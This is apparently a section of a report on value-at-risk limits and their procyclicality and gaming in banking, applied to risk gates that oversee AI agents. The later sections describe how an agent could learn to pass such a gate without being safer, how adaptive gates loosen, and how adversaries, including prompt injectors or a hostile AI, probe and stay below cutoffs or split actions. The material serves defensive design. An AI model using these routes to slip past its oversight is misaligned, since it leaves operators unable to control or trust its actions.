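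Logs of ordinary work are the best remedy for agents behaving differently when they recognise a test, but once a gate is running, the logs lack the outcomes of the actions it blocked. For low-stakes or reversible actions, a company can record those outcomes by running the gate in the background for a while, so that it scores every action and blocks none. It cannot safely do this with bulk deletions, so for those it has to rely on simulations, and it should allow for the possibility that the agent recognised them and behaved differently.

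## Limits that loosen in calm times and tighten in bad ones

A company can keep its loss estimates current by recalculating them from recent records, as banks do every day with market prices. After a calm spell the estimates are low, so the same dollar limit permits larger positions. After a bad day the estimates jump, and the limit permits much smaller ones. Economists call this tendency procyclicality because it amplifies both calm periods and crises.

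### One bad day

RiskMetrics, the method that J.P. Morgan gave away in 1994, updates its estimate of risk with one line of arithmetic:

today's variance = 0.94 × yesterday's variance + 0.06 × (latest return)²

Value at risk rises in proportion to volatility, which is the square root of the variance and measures the typical size of a daily price movement. Suppose volatility is 1% a day and the market then falls by 5%. The new variance is 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 25 = 2.44 squared percentage points, so volatility rises to 1.56%. Value at risk has risen by 56% overnight, and a firm that was at its limit must cut its positions by about 36%. Other firms with similar positions and models have to cut theirs on the same day.

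A calm period beforehand makes the cut larger. If daily movements shrink to 0.5% for 30 days, estimated volatility falls from 1% to about 0.61%, and a firm at its limit can hold 65% more. The 5% fall then costs the firm 65% more money than it would have a month earlier. Value at risk also more than doubles, so the firm must sell 55% of its positions.

### Selling that causes more selling

In *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001), Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues objected that banks' models treat risk like the weather, which a forecast does not change. Market risk depends partly on how traders respond to the forecast. If prices fall and every firm's limit requires it to sell, the selling pushes prices down further, which raises measured risk and requires more selling. The limits also remove potential buyers, because a hedge fund that would buy at the low price cannot if its own value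 at risk is at the limit.

They give the example of the dollar's fall from 131 to 112 yen over two days in October 1998, when many banks, hedge funds and companies that had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets all tried to get out together. The 1987 stock market crash was similar, because many institutions were following the same strategy of selling futures as prices fell. Both cases are good evidence that identical strategies can deepen a crash, but weaker evidence against value at risk, since the selling came largely from automatic sell orders and hedging rules.

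Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004), in *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*, simulated a market with and without a value-at-risk constraint. With the constraint, prices were lower on average and volatility was higher. But the result depends on the model. Leippold, Trojani and Vanini (2006), in *Equilibrium impact of value-at-risk regulation*, found that the constraint could raise or lower the volatility of shares. In their model, banks anticipate the constraint and change their hedging, which can lead them to take more risk when volatility is high.

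A later model may explain why the limits look harmless for so long. In Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand's *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (2010), financial firms with plenty of capital absorb shocks, so volatility stays below the level that news alone would produce. Once losses have used up much of the firms' capital, they sell into a falling market and volatility rises well above that level. A risk model fitted to the calm period would therefore underestimate the danger.

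### What banks did in 2008

The best evidence from real banks is in Adrian and Shin's *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (2014), which covers eight large US banks and securities firms. Leverage is a bank's assets divided by its equity, the owners' money that absorbs losses. If a bank keeps its value at risk equal to its equity, then

leverage = 1 / (value at risk per dollar of assets)

A bank with $10 billion of equity and a value at risk of 4 cents per dollar can hold $250 billion of assets. If value at risk rises by 56%, to 6.24 cents, it can hold only $160 billion and has to shed $90 billion, even if it has lost nothing.

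Between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, average leverage fell by more than five of its pre-crisis standard deviations, while the ratio of value at risk to equity barely changed, as we would expect if the banks had been following the rule. The fit was looser over the whole sample. If value at risk per dollar doubles, leverage should halve under the rule, but the regressions, which use five of the firms, imply a fall of only 23% to 28%.

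The pattern also does not prove that value-at-risk limits caused the selling. Lenders were also withdrawing money, and changes in leverage were more closely correlated with the cost of insuring against the banks' default than with their value at risk. In Adrian and Shin's theory, creditors impose the limit. Because total assets are the numerator of leverage and the denominator of value at risk per dollar of assets, the two ratios would show some negative relation even if banks ignored value at risk.

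A clearer fault is that such limits tighten too late. The volatility implied by option prices, which reflects what traders expect, peaked in December 2008. The banks' reported value at risk per dollar peaked in June 2009, because they calculated it from a window of past data. A limit based on that figure would have been tightest six months after implied volatility peaked.

### Risk really is higher in a crisis

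Defenders of these limits reply that a limit should tighten when danger increases. Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a derivatives trade, demand initial margin, a deposit that covers losses if one side defaults. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, the margin on some contracts doubled or tripled. Vause and Murphy (2022), in *The costs and benefits of reducing the cyclicality of margin models*, note that possible losses from a default had also grown, so margin naturally rises in such periods. Murphy and Vause (2021), in *A CBA of APC*, write that the 2020 stress did not cause the widespread fear of defaults that the 2008 crisis had.

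This is a good argument against fixed limits. But a limit that is right for each firm can still be harmful when every firm obeys it at once. A formula that uses only past prices cannot show how much of a rise in measured risk came from news and how much came from other firms' selling.

A rise in value at risk does not always force anyone to sell. The eight largest US banks' combined value at risk for shares averaged $669.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, the highest since the fourth quarter of 2020, when it was $692 million (Buttle, 2026, *Equity VAR at top US banks hits highest level since 2020*). Larger positions may explain part of the increase, since the face value of US banks' equity swaps rose by 16% in the same quarter, to $5.5 trillion (Buttle, 2026, *Equity swaps notional jumps by record $766bn at US G-Sibs*). There is no sign in these figures that limits were making banks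 reduce their positions.

Capital rules can tighten in two ways after a bad spell, because value at risk rises and backtesting exceptions raise the multiplier applied to it. If value at risk rises by 56% and a fifth exception moves the multiplier from 3 to 3.4, the required capital rises by 77%.

### Longer memories, floors and buffers

The simplest remedy is to make the estimate react more slowly, by giving yesterday's variance more weight.

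| Weight on yesterday's variance | Rise in value at risk after a 5% loss, from 1% volatility | Days to register half of a lasting change in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 56% | 11 |
| 0.97 | 31% | 23 |
| 0.99 | 11% | 69 |

With a weight of 0.99, one bad day hardly changes the estimate, but if the market has become permanently riskier, the estimate will be too low for months. A longer history has a similar effect. Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues argued that forecasts are more precise with longer histories, such as ten years, whereas banks used the one-year minimum that the rules required.

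Other remedies leave the model alone and adjust its result. Suppose a margin model asks for $100 in calm periods and $300 in a crisis:

| Remedy | Calm | Crisis | Crisis ÷ calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $300 | 3 |
| Floor of $150 | $150 | $300 | 2 |
| Buffer of 25%, released in a crisis | $125 | $300 | 2.4 |
| 25% weight on a past crisis that required $300 | $150 | $300 | 2 |
| Cap of $250 | $100 | $250 | 2.5 |

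The floor, the buffer and the weight on a past crisis all cost money in calm periods, which is most of the time. Murphy and Vause cite earlier work showing that buffers have to be large to do much good, because risk in the worst periods is so far above its usual level. The cap costs nothing in calm periods but leaves $50 uncovered in the crisis. If a member then defaults, the clearing house's shared default fund has to pay. The weight on a past crisis can leave a gap too. If a new crisis required $400, the formula would give only 0.75 × $400 + 0.25 × $300 = $375.

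Vause and Murphy compared these remedies on a single yen-dollar futures contract, keeping only versions that passed a simple backtest. Making margin react more slowly reduced both its sudden jumps and its overall range at fairly low cost. The cap reduced sudden jumps much more than the floor did, because most large jumps start from an average level of margin, where a floor has no effect. The three remedies in European rules (the floor, the buffer and the weight on a past crisis) also worked but generally cost more. The ranking was somewhat different for other portfolios, so they suggest that regulators set a target for stability and let each clearing house find the cheapest way to meet it.

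*The impulsive approach to procyclicality* (Perez and Murphy, 2025) found that permanently keeping data from a past crisis in the calculation, known as a stressed period, worked better than a buffer. It also found that some widely used models overreact to a sudden jump in volatility, so part of their tightening is a mistake.

A person can also override the limit. Goldman Sachs exceeded its internal trading limits 16 times during one volatile half-year and temporarily raised its firm-wide limit, according to *Goldman breached VAR limit 16 times in H1*. Raising a limit avoids forced selling, but a limit that managers raise whenever it would restrict trading offers little protection. Danielsson, Macrae and colleagues (2016) argue in *Why macropru can end up being procyclical* that regulators' discretionary policies, though meant to dampen the cycle, can sometimes reinforce it, depending on how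 the regulators measure risk.

### A gate that adjusts itself

A gate for AI agents can have the same problem if it recalibrates itself. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed a method for data that change over time, which ordinary conformal calibration does not allow for. Applied to a gate, it would forecast a loss for each action that the action should exceed only at some allowed rate, such as 1%. After each outcome, the rate changes:

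new allowed rate = old allowed rate + g × (target − error)

Here the error is 1 if the loss exceeded the forecast and 0 otherwise, and g sets the step size. A higher allowed rate means a lower percentile, so the forecast falls and more actions fall within the limit.

With g = 0.01 and a target of 1%, each quiet action raises the allowed rate by 0.01 percentage points and each error lowers it by 0.99, so it takes 99 quiet actions to offset one error. Starting from 1%, a single error cuts the allowed rate to 0.01%, which moves the gate from the 99th to the 99.99th percentile. A second error immediately after takes the rate below zero. The forecast loss is then infinite, and the gate blocks roughly the next 98 actions. Blocked actions cause no errors, so the rate climbs back and the gate reopens even if nobody has fixed the fault.

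Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps the observed error rate differs from the target by at most

(the larger of a and 1 − a, plus g) / (g × T)

where a is the initial allowed rate. With the numbers above, this is 100/T. After 10,000 predictions, the error rate is within one percentage point of the target, whatever the data look like. The guarantee covers only this average, so it permits errors to cluster. If the customer-service agent performed 10,000 actions without an error, a hundred errors in a row would still leave the average just under 1%. By then the gate would offer little resistance, because 9,900 quiet actions are enough to raise the allowed rate from 1% to 100%, where every action passes.

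The rule also loosens the gate when the agent makes errors less often than the target allows. Only 0.5% of bulk deletions destroy live accounts. If the gate had a separate allowed rate for deletions, errors would be too rare to stop that rate from rising, even if every deletion ran unchecked. A 1% target is far too high for a harm that costs $1,000,000, but the method would still adjust the gate towards it.

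Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks, with a 10% target and a g of 0.005. It performed well on all of them, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis, where a fixed allowed rate failed badly. These results were measured on stock prices, where each outcome is known the next day. The effect at a gate is inferred from the formula, and discovering harm late would make it worse. If a company learned of errors 1,000 actions late, the gate would count all 1,000 as quiet and raise the allowed rate from 1% to 11% before the first correction.

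A smaller g makes every adjustment smaller, including the response to real danger. Gibbs and Candès found that if g is too small, the method behaves much like one that never adapts.

### When worse becomes normal

Gibbs and Candès also recommend recalculating the percentiles from recent data, as they did with the last 1,250 trading days. This makes sense for stocks, but at a gate it can make a gradual deterioration the new baseline.

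Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and a gate sends an action to reviewers if its predicted loss is above the previous day's 99th percentile. The predicted losses follow a power law with a tail index of 1, and they grow by 1% a day, perhaps because the company keeps giving the agent wider permissions. About 101 actions exceed the cutoff each day, instead of the 100 that would if losses weren't growing. After 70 days the predicted losses have doubled, and after a year they are almost 38 times as large, but the reviewers still receive about 101 actions a day. If the gate had kept the first day's cutoff, they would have received about 200 a day after 70 days and 3,800 a day after a year.

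The adaptive rule does not correct this if it defines an error as a loss above the recalculated forecast, because the error rate then stays near 1% while the losses grow. Defining an error as a loss above a fixed sum, such as $500, would reveal the change. A company could also keep its original calibration cases and regularly compare new actions with them, although it would eventually have to replace cases that no longer describe the agent's work. Someone should replace them deliberately, after checking why the numbers have moved.

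### One shock, many agents

Sudden tightening can overwhelm a company's reviewers even when the new estimates are right. Suppose the limit is $150, so refunds with a value at risk of $100 run unchecked. After one bad loss, the company raises all its estimates by 56%, as RiskMetrics would. Each refund now has a value at risk of $156, and all 9,950 of the day's refunds go to review at once. Reviewing them takes about 332 hours, and the reviewers have to find any truly dangerous actions among them.

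If fifty agents share one calibration, the same loss can stop all fifty, including those whose work has nothing to do with the fault. The shared budget in Mohammadi's simulation had a similar effect, leaving agents with little room to buy after a burst of orders. Similar risk models made banks sell together in much the same way, and when a bank sells, it lowers prices and causes losses at other banks. It is less certain that stopping agents together leads to further losses, because a refund waiting in a queue does not make the next refund more likely to be wrong.

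A feedback loop is more plausible when agents trade or buy in the same market, or when stopping a task halfway causes damage, such as an interrupted data transfer that leaves records split between two systems. Blocked agents may also retry or look for another route, which adds to the queue. These are reasonable inferences from finance, but they are not based on measurements of gates.

Some of the financial remedies carry over fairly directly. A cap on the allowed rate works like a floor on margin, because it limits how far a calm spell can loosen the gate. If g is 0.01 and the rate can never rise above 2%, three errors in a row are enough to stop everything, however long the calm lasted. The drawback is extra reviews in ordinary periods. Past incidents can also stay in the calibration data permanently, like a stressed period in a margin model, though an old incident may be a poor guide to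 a new agent.

Tightening should usually stay automatic, since even a short delay in raising the charges led to overruns in Mohammadi's simulation. Loosening is rarely as urgent, so a company can require a person to approve it. To keep one fault from stopping every agent, the company can first tighten the limit for the type of action that failed, and then tighten it for other types only if the same cause might affect them.

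## How traders and banks gamed value-at-risk limits

Traders earn bonuses on profitable positions, and banks prefer to hold little capital against them, so both benefit when measured risk is low. They can lower measured risk without reducing actual risk by moving losses beyond the quantile, exploiting errors in the estimate, or changing the model.

### Moving losses beyond the quantile

Suppose a trader sells protection for $20,000 against an event that has a 0.9% chance of happening and would cost the trader $1,000,000. The trader has a 99.1% chance of gaining $20,000 and otherwise loses $980,000. Because the chance of a gain exceeds 99%, the 99% value at risk is −$20,000, which is a gain.

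The sale can even bring a desk back within a limit it had exceeded. Suppose the limit is $100,000, and the desk already holds an unrelated position with a 5% chance of losing $120,000. Its value at risk is $120,000. After the sale, the desk loses at most $100,000 in 99.1% of cases, so its value at risk falls to $100,000. The desk now complies with its limit because it has taken on a new risk of losing almost a million dollars. Even protection sold for $5,000, which would lose the desk $4,000 on average, would lower its value at risk.

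| Protection sold | Average profit | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contract | $11,000 | $20,000 gain | $880,000 |
| Two contracts on independent events | $22,000 | $960,000 | about $968,000 |
| A hundred contracts on the same event | $1,100,000 | $2,000,000 gain | $88,000,000 |

A trader who spreads the sales over two events has a 1.8% chance of a loss and breaches the limit, while one who sells a hundred contracts on a single event could lose $98 million but still shows a gain under value-at-risk. The limit therefore encourages traders to concentrate their risk.

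A company can get a similar result by dividing one liability among its subsidiaries. Weber (2018), in *Solvency II, or how to sweep the downside risk under the carpet*, studied the European Union's capital rules for insurers, which use value at risk. Suppose an insurer has a 5% chance of having to pay $1,000,000, so its 99% value at risk is $1,000,000. It sets up five subsidiaries, each of which agrees to pay the whole claim in a different fifth of the cases, depending, for example, on the region where the disaster happens. Each subsidiary then has a 1% chance of paying, so its 99% value at risk is $0. The five capital requirements therefore total $0, although the group still has a 5% chance of paying $1,000,000.

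Weber proves that firms with enough subsidiaries can greatly reduce their total requirement through such agreements. The trick fails if the regulator requires a consolidated balance sheet for the group, because the group's value at risk is still $1,000,000.

### An honest manager under the limit

Losses can end up beyond the quantile even if nobody wants to hide them. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) works out how a risk-averse manager would invest under a value-at-risk limit. The manager cares only about wealth at one future date and must keep it above a floor with a given probability, such as 99%. In the model, the market is complete, so the manager can buy a payment for any possible outcome at a known price. Prices move continuously, without jumps.

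This manager insures against moderately bad outcomes and leaves the worst ones uninsured. An example with three outcomes shows why. The manager has $100 and a floor of $90. Without a limit, the manager would spend on each outcome in proportion to its probability, as an investor with logarithmic utility does.

| Outcome | Chance | Price of $1 paid in that outcome | Wealth without a limit | Wealth with the limit |
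|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 95% | 91 cents | $104.40 | $102.87 |
| Bad | 4% | 6 cents | $66.67 | $90.00 |
| Worst | 1% | 3 cents | $33.33 | $32.85 |

To meet the limit, the manager must raise wealth in the bad outcome to $90, which costs $5.40 instead of $4.00. The extra $1.40 comes from the other two outcomes, so the manager ends up slightly poorer in the worst outcome than without the limit. The manager does not insure the worst outcome as well, because the limit does not require it and a dollar there costs three times its probability, compared with one and a half times in the bad outcome.

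The limit lets a manager leave some outcomes uninsured, and Basak and Shapiro prove that the manager always chooses the worst ones, whatever the manager's wealth or attitude to risk. In their calibrated examples, losses in those outcomes were 1% to 10% larger than with no limit. That increase is modest, and the more serious failing is that the limit gives no protection against the disasters it is meant to prevent.

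They compared this with a limit on expected losses, which caps the present value of all shortfalls below the floor. Under that limit, the manager partly insures against the worst outcomes and loses less in them than with no limit. Losses in the worst outcomes were often two to ten times as large under the value-at-risk limit as under the expected-loss limit. The multiple depends on how strict the expected-loss limit is, and in one case it fell from about ten to two and a half when the permitted expected loss rose from 0.5% to 2% of initial wealth.

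The limit can also make the manager gamble. If the date is near and the manager could still end up either above the floor or far below it, the best policy is to hold more shares than an unconstrained investor would, in the hope of finishing above it. Basak and Shapiro found that this raises market volatility when prices are falling. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, built on the same model and found that managers with such limits tend to reduce volatility, but with undesirable effects in some cases.

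The assumption that prices never jump matters. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds jumps and finds that the manager moves towards insuring every outcome, which eases the problem. But a manager who underestimates the jumps fails to meet the limit.

### Exploiting errors in the estimate

The manager in Basak and Shapiro's model knows the true probabilities, but real limits use estimates from past data, and a trader may know better than the risk department where those estimates are wrong. For example, if a market was unusually quiet over the period the data covers, a trader who expects the quiet to end can hold a large position there and stay within the limit.

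In *Using Value-at-Risk to Control Risk Taking*, Ju and Pearson (1998) studied traders who choose positions in this way. They tried three assumptions about what the trader wants and knows. Under all three, the estimated value at risk was too low on average, and in some circumstances the bias was very large. In the published version, they describe the trader as able to "game" the measurement system.

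They also found that the trader doesn't have to know about the errors. A bias can appear when the trader simply uses the estimates to build a portfolio. Suppose a trader divides a fixed sum among many markets so that the estimated risk is as low as possible. The calculation favours markets that happened to offset each other in the past data, and part of that was coincidence. For normally distributed returns, a standard approximation gives the size of the error:

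true value at risk ≈ estimated value at risk / (1 − number of markets / number of days of data)

With 50 markets, the true figure is 25% above the estimate for 250 days of data and twice the estimate for 100 days. If the trader had chosen the portfolio without looking at the data, the estimate would have been about right on average. The error comes from using the same data to choose the portfolio and to measure its risk.

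Ju and Pearson suggest raising the estimates to correct for the bias. This is sensible, but the correction depends on how the trader chooses positions, which a risk department may not know.

### Changing the model at JPMorgan

The best-known case of a changed model comes from JPMorgan, whose predecessor had popularised value at risk. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives in London. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes what happened.

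In January 2012 the portfolio pushed the bank over its firm-wide value-at-risk limit of $125 million for four days in a row. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase to $140 million. At the end of the month the office switched to a new model, and its reported value at risk fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach without the traders having to sell anything. By the end of March the portfolio's net face value had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion.

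The bank said it changed models because the old one overstated the risk, and it had begun work on the new one before the breach. A bank should be able to replace a poor model, but the Senate report found that staff expected the new one to lower the value-at-risk figure and pressed for quick approval. The new model was also badly built. People had to copy data between spreadsheets by hand, and the bank's own inquiry found that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which would have halved the estimate of volatility.

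The bank withdrew the model in May and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, put the cost of the episode at about $6.2 billion. The old model would not have predicted a loss of that size either, because it measured the risk of one day's trading and the losses built up over months. It would have been more useful for keeping the breach visible while the portfolio tripled.

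Managers had other warnings, because the office breached its risk limits and advisories more than 330 times between January and April. They mostly raised the limits or ignored them, so the new model was only one of several reasons the portfolio kept growing.

### Under-reporting when capital is short

Begley and colleagues looked for signs that banks in general report too little risk, using 497 quarterly reports from large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. A bank that is short of equity gains most from reporting a low value at risk, because the lower figure reduces the capital it must hold now, while any penalty comes later. If such banks under-report, their losses should exceed the value at risk they reported more often in the next quarter.

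When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. The average was 0.54 exceptions per quarter. A riskier bank should not have more exceptions, because it should also forecast larger losses. The comparison also accounts for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter.

An innocent explanation for the link between low equity and exceptions is that the banks with the worst models lost the most equity in 2008 and then kept having exceptions. To test this, Begley and colleagues used the boundary between Basel's green and yellow zones. A fifth exception within a year brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital multiplier, so a bank with four has a strong reason to avoid another. A bank with five has less reason, because it already faces much of that penalty. Banks just above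 the boundary had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it, and the link with low equity was stronger among the banks above it.

This makes the innocent explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because a bank with a poor model is also more likely to be above the boundary. Begley and colleagues therefore controlled for earlier exceptions, and still found the link with equity. They also found that when equity was low, banks' reported value at risk followed past market volatility less closely, which suggests that banks may have used their discretion over the model to keep the figure down.

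The link was stronger still when the whole financial system was under stress. The reports were thus least reliable when supervisors most needed them.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found the same tendency in lending. Among banks in the same loan syndicates, those with less capital reported lower risk. The effect was greater for large, risky and opaque loans, where estimates would be hardest for an outsider to check. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in loan prices, which suggests that they contained less information.

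The penalties for exceptions may be too small to stop banks from underreporting their value at risk. Under the 1996 rules, a bank with a true value at risk of $100 million and a multiplier of 3 needed $300 million of capital. If it reported $70 million, it needed only $210 million. Even if exceptions then raised its multiplier to the maximum of 4, it needed $280 million, still less than if it had reported honestly. The main deterrent was the supervisor's power to forbid the bank from using its model.

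### Does expected shortfall close these routes?

Expected shortfall works well against the simplest ways of moving losses beyond the quantile. The protection contract that showed a gain of $20,000 has an expected shortfall of $880,000. Splitting a liability among subsidiaries also stops working. Each of the insurer's five subsidiaries has an expected shortfall of $1,000,000, so the split raises the total from $1,000,000 to $5,000,000.

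Basak and Shapiro's result suggests the same conclusion, but their expected-loss limit differs slightly from expected shortfall. Their limit counts losses below a fixed floor, while the cutoff for expected shortfall is a quantile, which moves when the manager changes the portfolio.

Under an expected-shortfall limit, a trader can still make losses rarer and larger. A 0.5% chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-200,000 chance of losing $1 billion have the same 99% expected shortfall, $500,000, but nobody can check a probability of one in 200,000 against a few years of records. If the true chance were one in 20,000, the expected shortfall would be $5 million, and the trader would probably have left before anyone found out.

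Expected shortfall may therefore give traders more reason to exploit errors in the estimate. Suppose a trader can choose among ten independent positions, each with the same daily risk as one access change. At least one of the ten will almost certainly show no loss in 1,000 days of data, so its estimated expected shortfall will be $0 instead of $50,000.

Expected shortfall also does not prevent anyone from changing the model. If a spreadsheet error halves the estimate of volatility, it halves both value-at-risk and expected shortfall. A better protection is to take the choice of model away from the people it limits. Regulators do this when they write the formula themselves, as in Basel's standardised approach, though a common formula will be wrong for some banks. A bank that keeps its own model can run the old and new versions side by side and hold the desk to the higher risk estimate until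 someone outside the desk has explained the difference.

### What an AI agent could do without intent

An AI agent can learn to exploit a quantile limit without knowing what a quantile is. If a company trains an agent with a gate in place and rewards it for finishing tasks, actions the gate lets through have an advantage over actions that wait for review. Training then makes the agent more likely to choose actions with low estimated risk, whether or not their true risk is low.

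Training could teach an agent to move losses beyond the quantile. Suppose the customer-service agent has to remove duplicate accounts, and the gate has a limit of $50 at the 99% level. Removing them one at a time has a 3% chance of wasting $60 of staff time, so the value at risk is $60 and the task goes to review. Deleting them in bulk has a 0.5% chance of losing $1,000,000, so the value at risk is $0 and the task runs at once. If a tenth of reviewed tasks miss their deadline, and the agent earns one point for each task finished correctly and on time, it averages at most 0.9 points with the careful method and 0.995 with bulk deletion, so training would favour bulk deletion.

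The company could correct this by subtracting the full amount of each loss from the reward. The bulk deletion would then cost $5,000 on average and the careful method $1.80. But the agent can learn from a disaster only if one occurs in training, and a harm as rare as the one from the access change may never occur there.

A company can exploit errors in the gate's estimates even if its agents have learned nothing about the gate. Suppose it tests 20 versions of an agent, each with a true risk of $100 per task. The gate's estimates are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of $10. If the company deploys the version with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be about $81 on average. The company has selected the version whose risk the gate underestimates most, as Ju and Pearson's trader does with portfolios.

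Retrying has the same effect, because an agent that is refused and then tries ten other versions of the same action gives the gate ten more chances to pass it by mistake. These are inferences from arithmetic and from the behaviour of traders. The size of the effect in a trained agent would depend on how much its training rewarded approval.

An agent is less likely to change the model by accident. It would have to alter the gate's code, its calibration records or the registry that classifies actions, and a company can deny it access to all three. But if the gate recalibrates itself on the agent's own actions, a long run of harmless ones loosens the limit even though no one has changed the model. Otherwise the people who run the agent are the greater risk. A team with a long review queue has much the same reason as JPMorgan's traders to welcome a new scoring model, especially one that halves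 the queue.

Two precautions follow from the finance evidence. The team that benefits from fewer reviews should not approve changes to the gate. The company should also check its agents against a second risk estimate that is made from different data and is not used to train or select them. If the gate's estimates fall from one version of the agent to the next while the second estimate stays the same, the agent has probably become better at passing the gate without becoming safer.

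## Adversaries who learn where the cutoff is

An agent trained with a gate in place may drift towards actions that pass, even if nobody intends it, but an adversary looks for such actions deliberately. The adversary could be a thief who opens customer accounts to claim false refunds, a person who plants instructions in a webpage that the agent reads, or an AI system working against the company that runs it. A fixed cutoff helps all of them because they can find it by trial and error and then stay just below it.

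### What each answer gives away

Suppose the gate allows refunds up to a secret limit between $0 and $1,024. A request for $512 either passes or goes to review, and either result rules out half the range. Ten requests, each halving the remaining range, locate the limit to within a dollar, and a range of about a million dollars would take twenty. After that, every request just below the limit passes until the limit changes. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) warn in *Strategic Classification* that secrecy is not a robust defence, because outsiders can often learn a rule from its outcomes.

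If the limit is public, adversaries don't have to search for it. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so some customers deposit $9,000 at a time to avoid a report. Bankers call this structuring, or smurfing, and US law makes it a crime. Banks must add up the cash deposits that they know one customer made on the same day, but the customer can still return the next day or use another bank. The small coupons in Chen's refund tests and the small orders in Mohammadi's purchasing simulation got past the limits in the same way.

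An adversary facing a quantile limit may not need to know the limit's dollar amount. A bulk deletion with an assumed 0.5% chance of disaster has a 99% value at risk of $0, so it passes under any limit. But the 0.5% is based on ordinary mistakes. If an adversary picks which accounts to delete, the chance may be close to 100%, and the gate still calculates $0.

### Setting the cutoff with the response in mind

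Strategic classification is the study of rules that people can see and respond to. In the model by Hardt and colleagues, one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. Each applicant can then change their data, and does so if acceptance is worth more than the money or effort it takes. The first player wants to classify people correctly by their *original* data.

Their opening example is a school that wants to admit families that already own at least 100 books, because pupils from homes with many books tend to do well. If a book costs $10 and a place is worth $500 to a family, a family will buy up to 50 books to get in, so a cutoff of 100 would admit families that started with 50. The school should set the cutoff at 150, which only families that started with about 100 or more will bother to reach.

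A company would have to make its gate's cutoff stricter too. If an adversary would find it worthwhile to lower an action's risk score by up to 20 points, and the company wants to stop every action that would otherwise score above 60, it has to set the cutoff at 40. Honest actions that score between 40 and 60 then go to review, unless their users also lower the score. If lowering the score takes no effort, adversaries can get below any cutoff the company sets.

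The shift works well when costs are what Hardt and colleagues call separable. Roughly, this means that each state has a number, and the cost of moving to a higher state is the difference between the two numbers. The best rule is then a cutoff on that number, because treating two states differently achieves nothing if they are equally hard to fake. By the same reasoning, a gate should rely more on things that are hard to fake, such as a customer's years of purchases, than on the reason someone gives for a refund. For arbitrary costs, even finding a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable.

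Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, with simulated gaming. It did better than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumptions about how hard gaming is were somewhat wrong. But the model assumes each applicant submits data only once, so stopping someone who can make many small requests requires a different response.

### Charging for the running total

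*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* proves that splitting saves nothing if the charge for each action depends on what came before. Let E be the exposure so far, such as the total refunded to one customer, and let Φ be a function that starts at zero and never falls as E grows. An action that adds an amount e to the exposure has the charge

charge = Φ(E + e) − Φ(E)

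Now add up the charges for several actions in a row. Each intermediate value of Φ appears once with a plus sign, at the end of one action, and once with a minus sign, at the start of the next. These cancel, which mathematicians call telescoping, and leave

total charge = Φ(final exposure) − Φ(starting exposure)

The charge depends only on the total, so the number and size of the steps no longer matter. Under Chen's refund formula, 1.5 × (total − $50), the first of ten $50 refunds adds no charge and each of the other nine adds 75 units. The sum is 675 units, the same as for a single $500 refund.

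The same formula can partly fix the problem with deletions. Let Φ be the 99% value at risk of all the deletions so far combined. If the deletions are independent, the third one raises Φ from $0 to $1,000,000, so the formula charges $1,000,000 for it. If they all depend on one shared fault, Φ stays at $0 and the formula gives no protection.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* also states two conditions that an adversary could try to break. The system must update the exposure before it prices the next action. Otherwise it would price each of ten simultaneous $50 requests against a total of $0 and charge nothing for any of them. The exposure must also capture everything in the account's history that affects the loss. If it includes only the number of deleted files, deleting a database and its backup counts the same as deleting two unimportant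 files.

### Accounts that nobody adds together

The theorem holds within what Chen calls a boundary, for example one legal entity, one type of action and one period of time. Splitting an action across boundaries still lowers the total charge. Under the refund formula above, a $500 refund to one customer has a charge of 675 units. If two customers receive $250 each, the combined charge is 600, and if ten receive $50 each, it is zero. Opening a new session, acting through another agent or relabelling the action could have the same effect.

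*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) closes this gap by applying Φ to the combined exposure of all accounts under common control. The proof is short because the charge depends only on the total exposure, so dividing it among accounts doesn't change the charge. The difficulty is that the method assumes the company can see who controls each account.

A company can realistically apply one shared limit to its own agents, because it issues their credentials and can assign every agent, session and sub-agent to one account. Doing the same for outsiders is much less realistic, since a thief with ten stolen identities looks like ten customers. Linking accounts by address or payment card would catch some of these thieves, but would also make honest members of a household share one limit.

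### Random review

A cutoff sends only the actions above it to review, so an adversary who knows where it is can avoid review by staying below it. Random review makes every action risky for the adversary, because any of them might be checked. The theory behind random review comes from inspection games, which researchers developed during the Cold War to plan how to check compliance with arms-control treaties.

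Suppose an adversary gains G if a harmful action gets through and loses P if a reviewer catches it. Reviewers look at a random share q of all actions and recognise a fraction d of the harmful ones they see. The chance of getting caught is q × d, so the adversary's average profit is

(1 − qd) × G − qd × P

This is zero or less when

q ≥ G / (d × (G + P))

Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, give the same expression for the inspection rate in equilibrium.

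| Loss if caught | Review rate needed if reviewers catch half | Review rate needed if reviewers catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 99 × gain | 2% | 1.1% |
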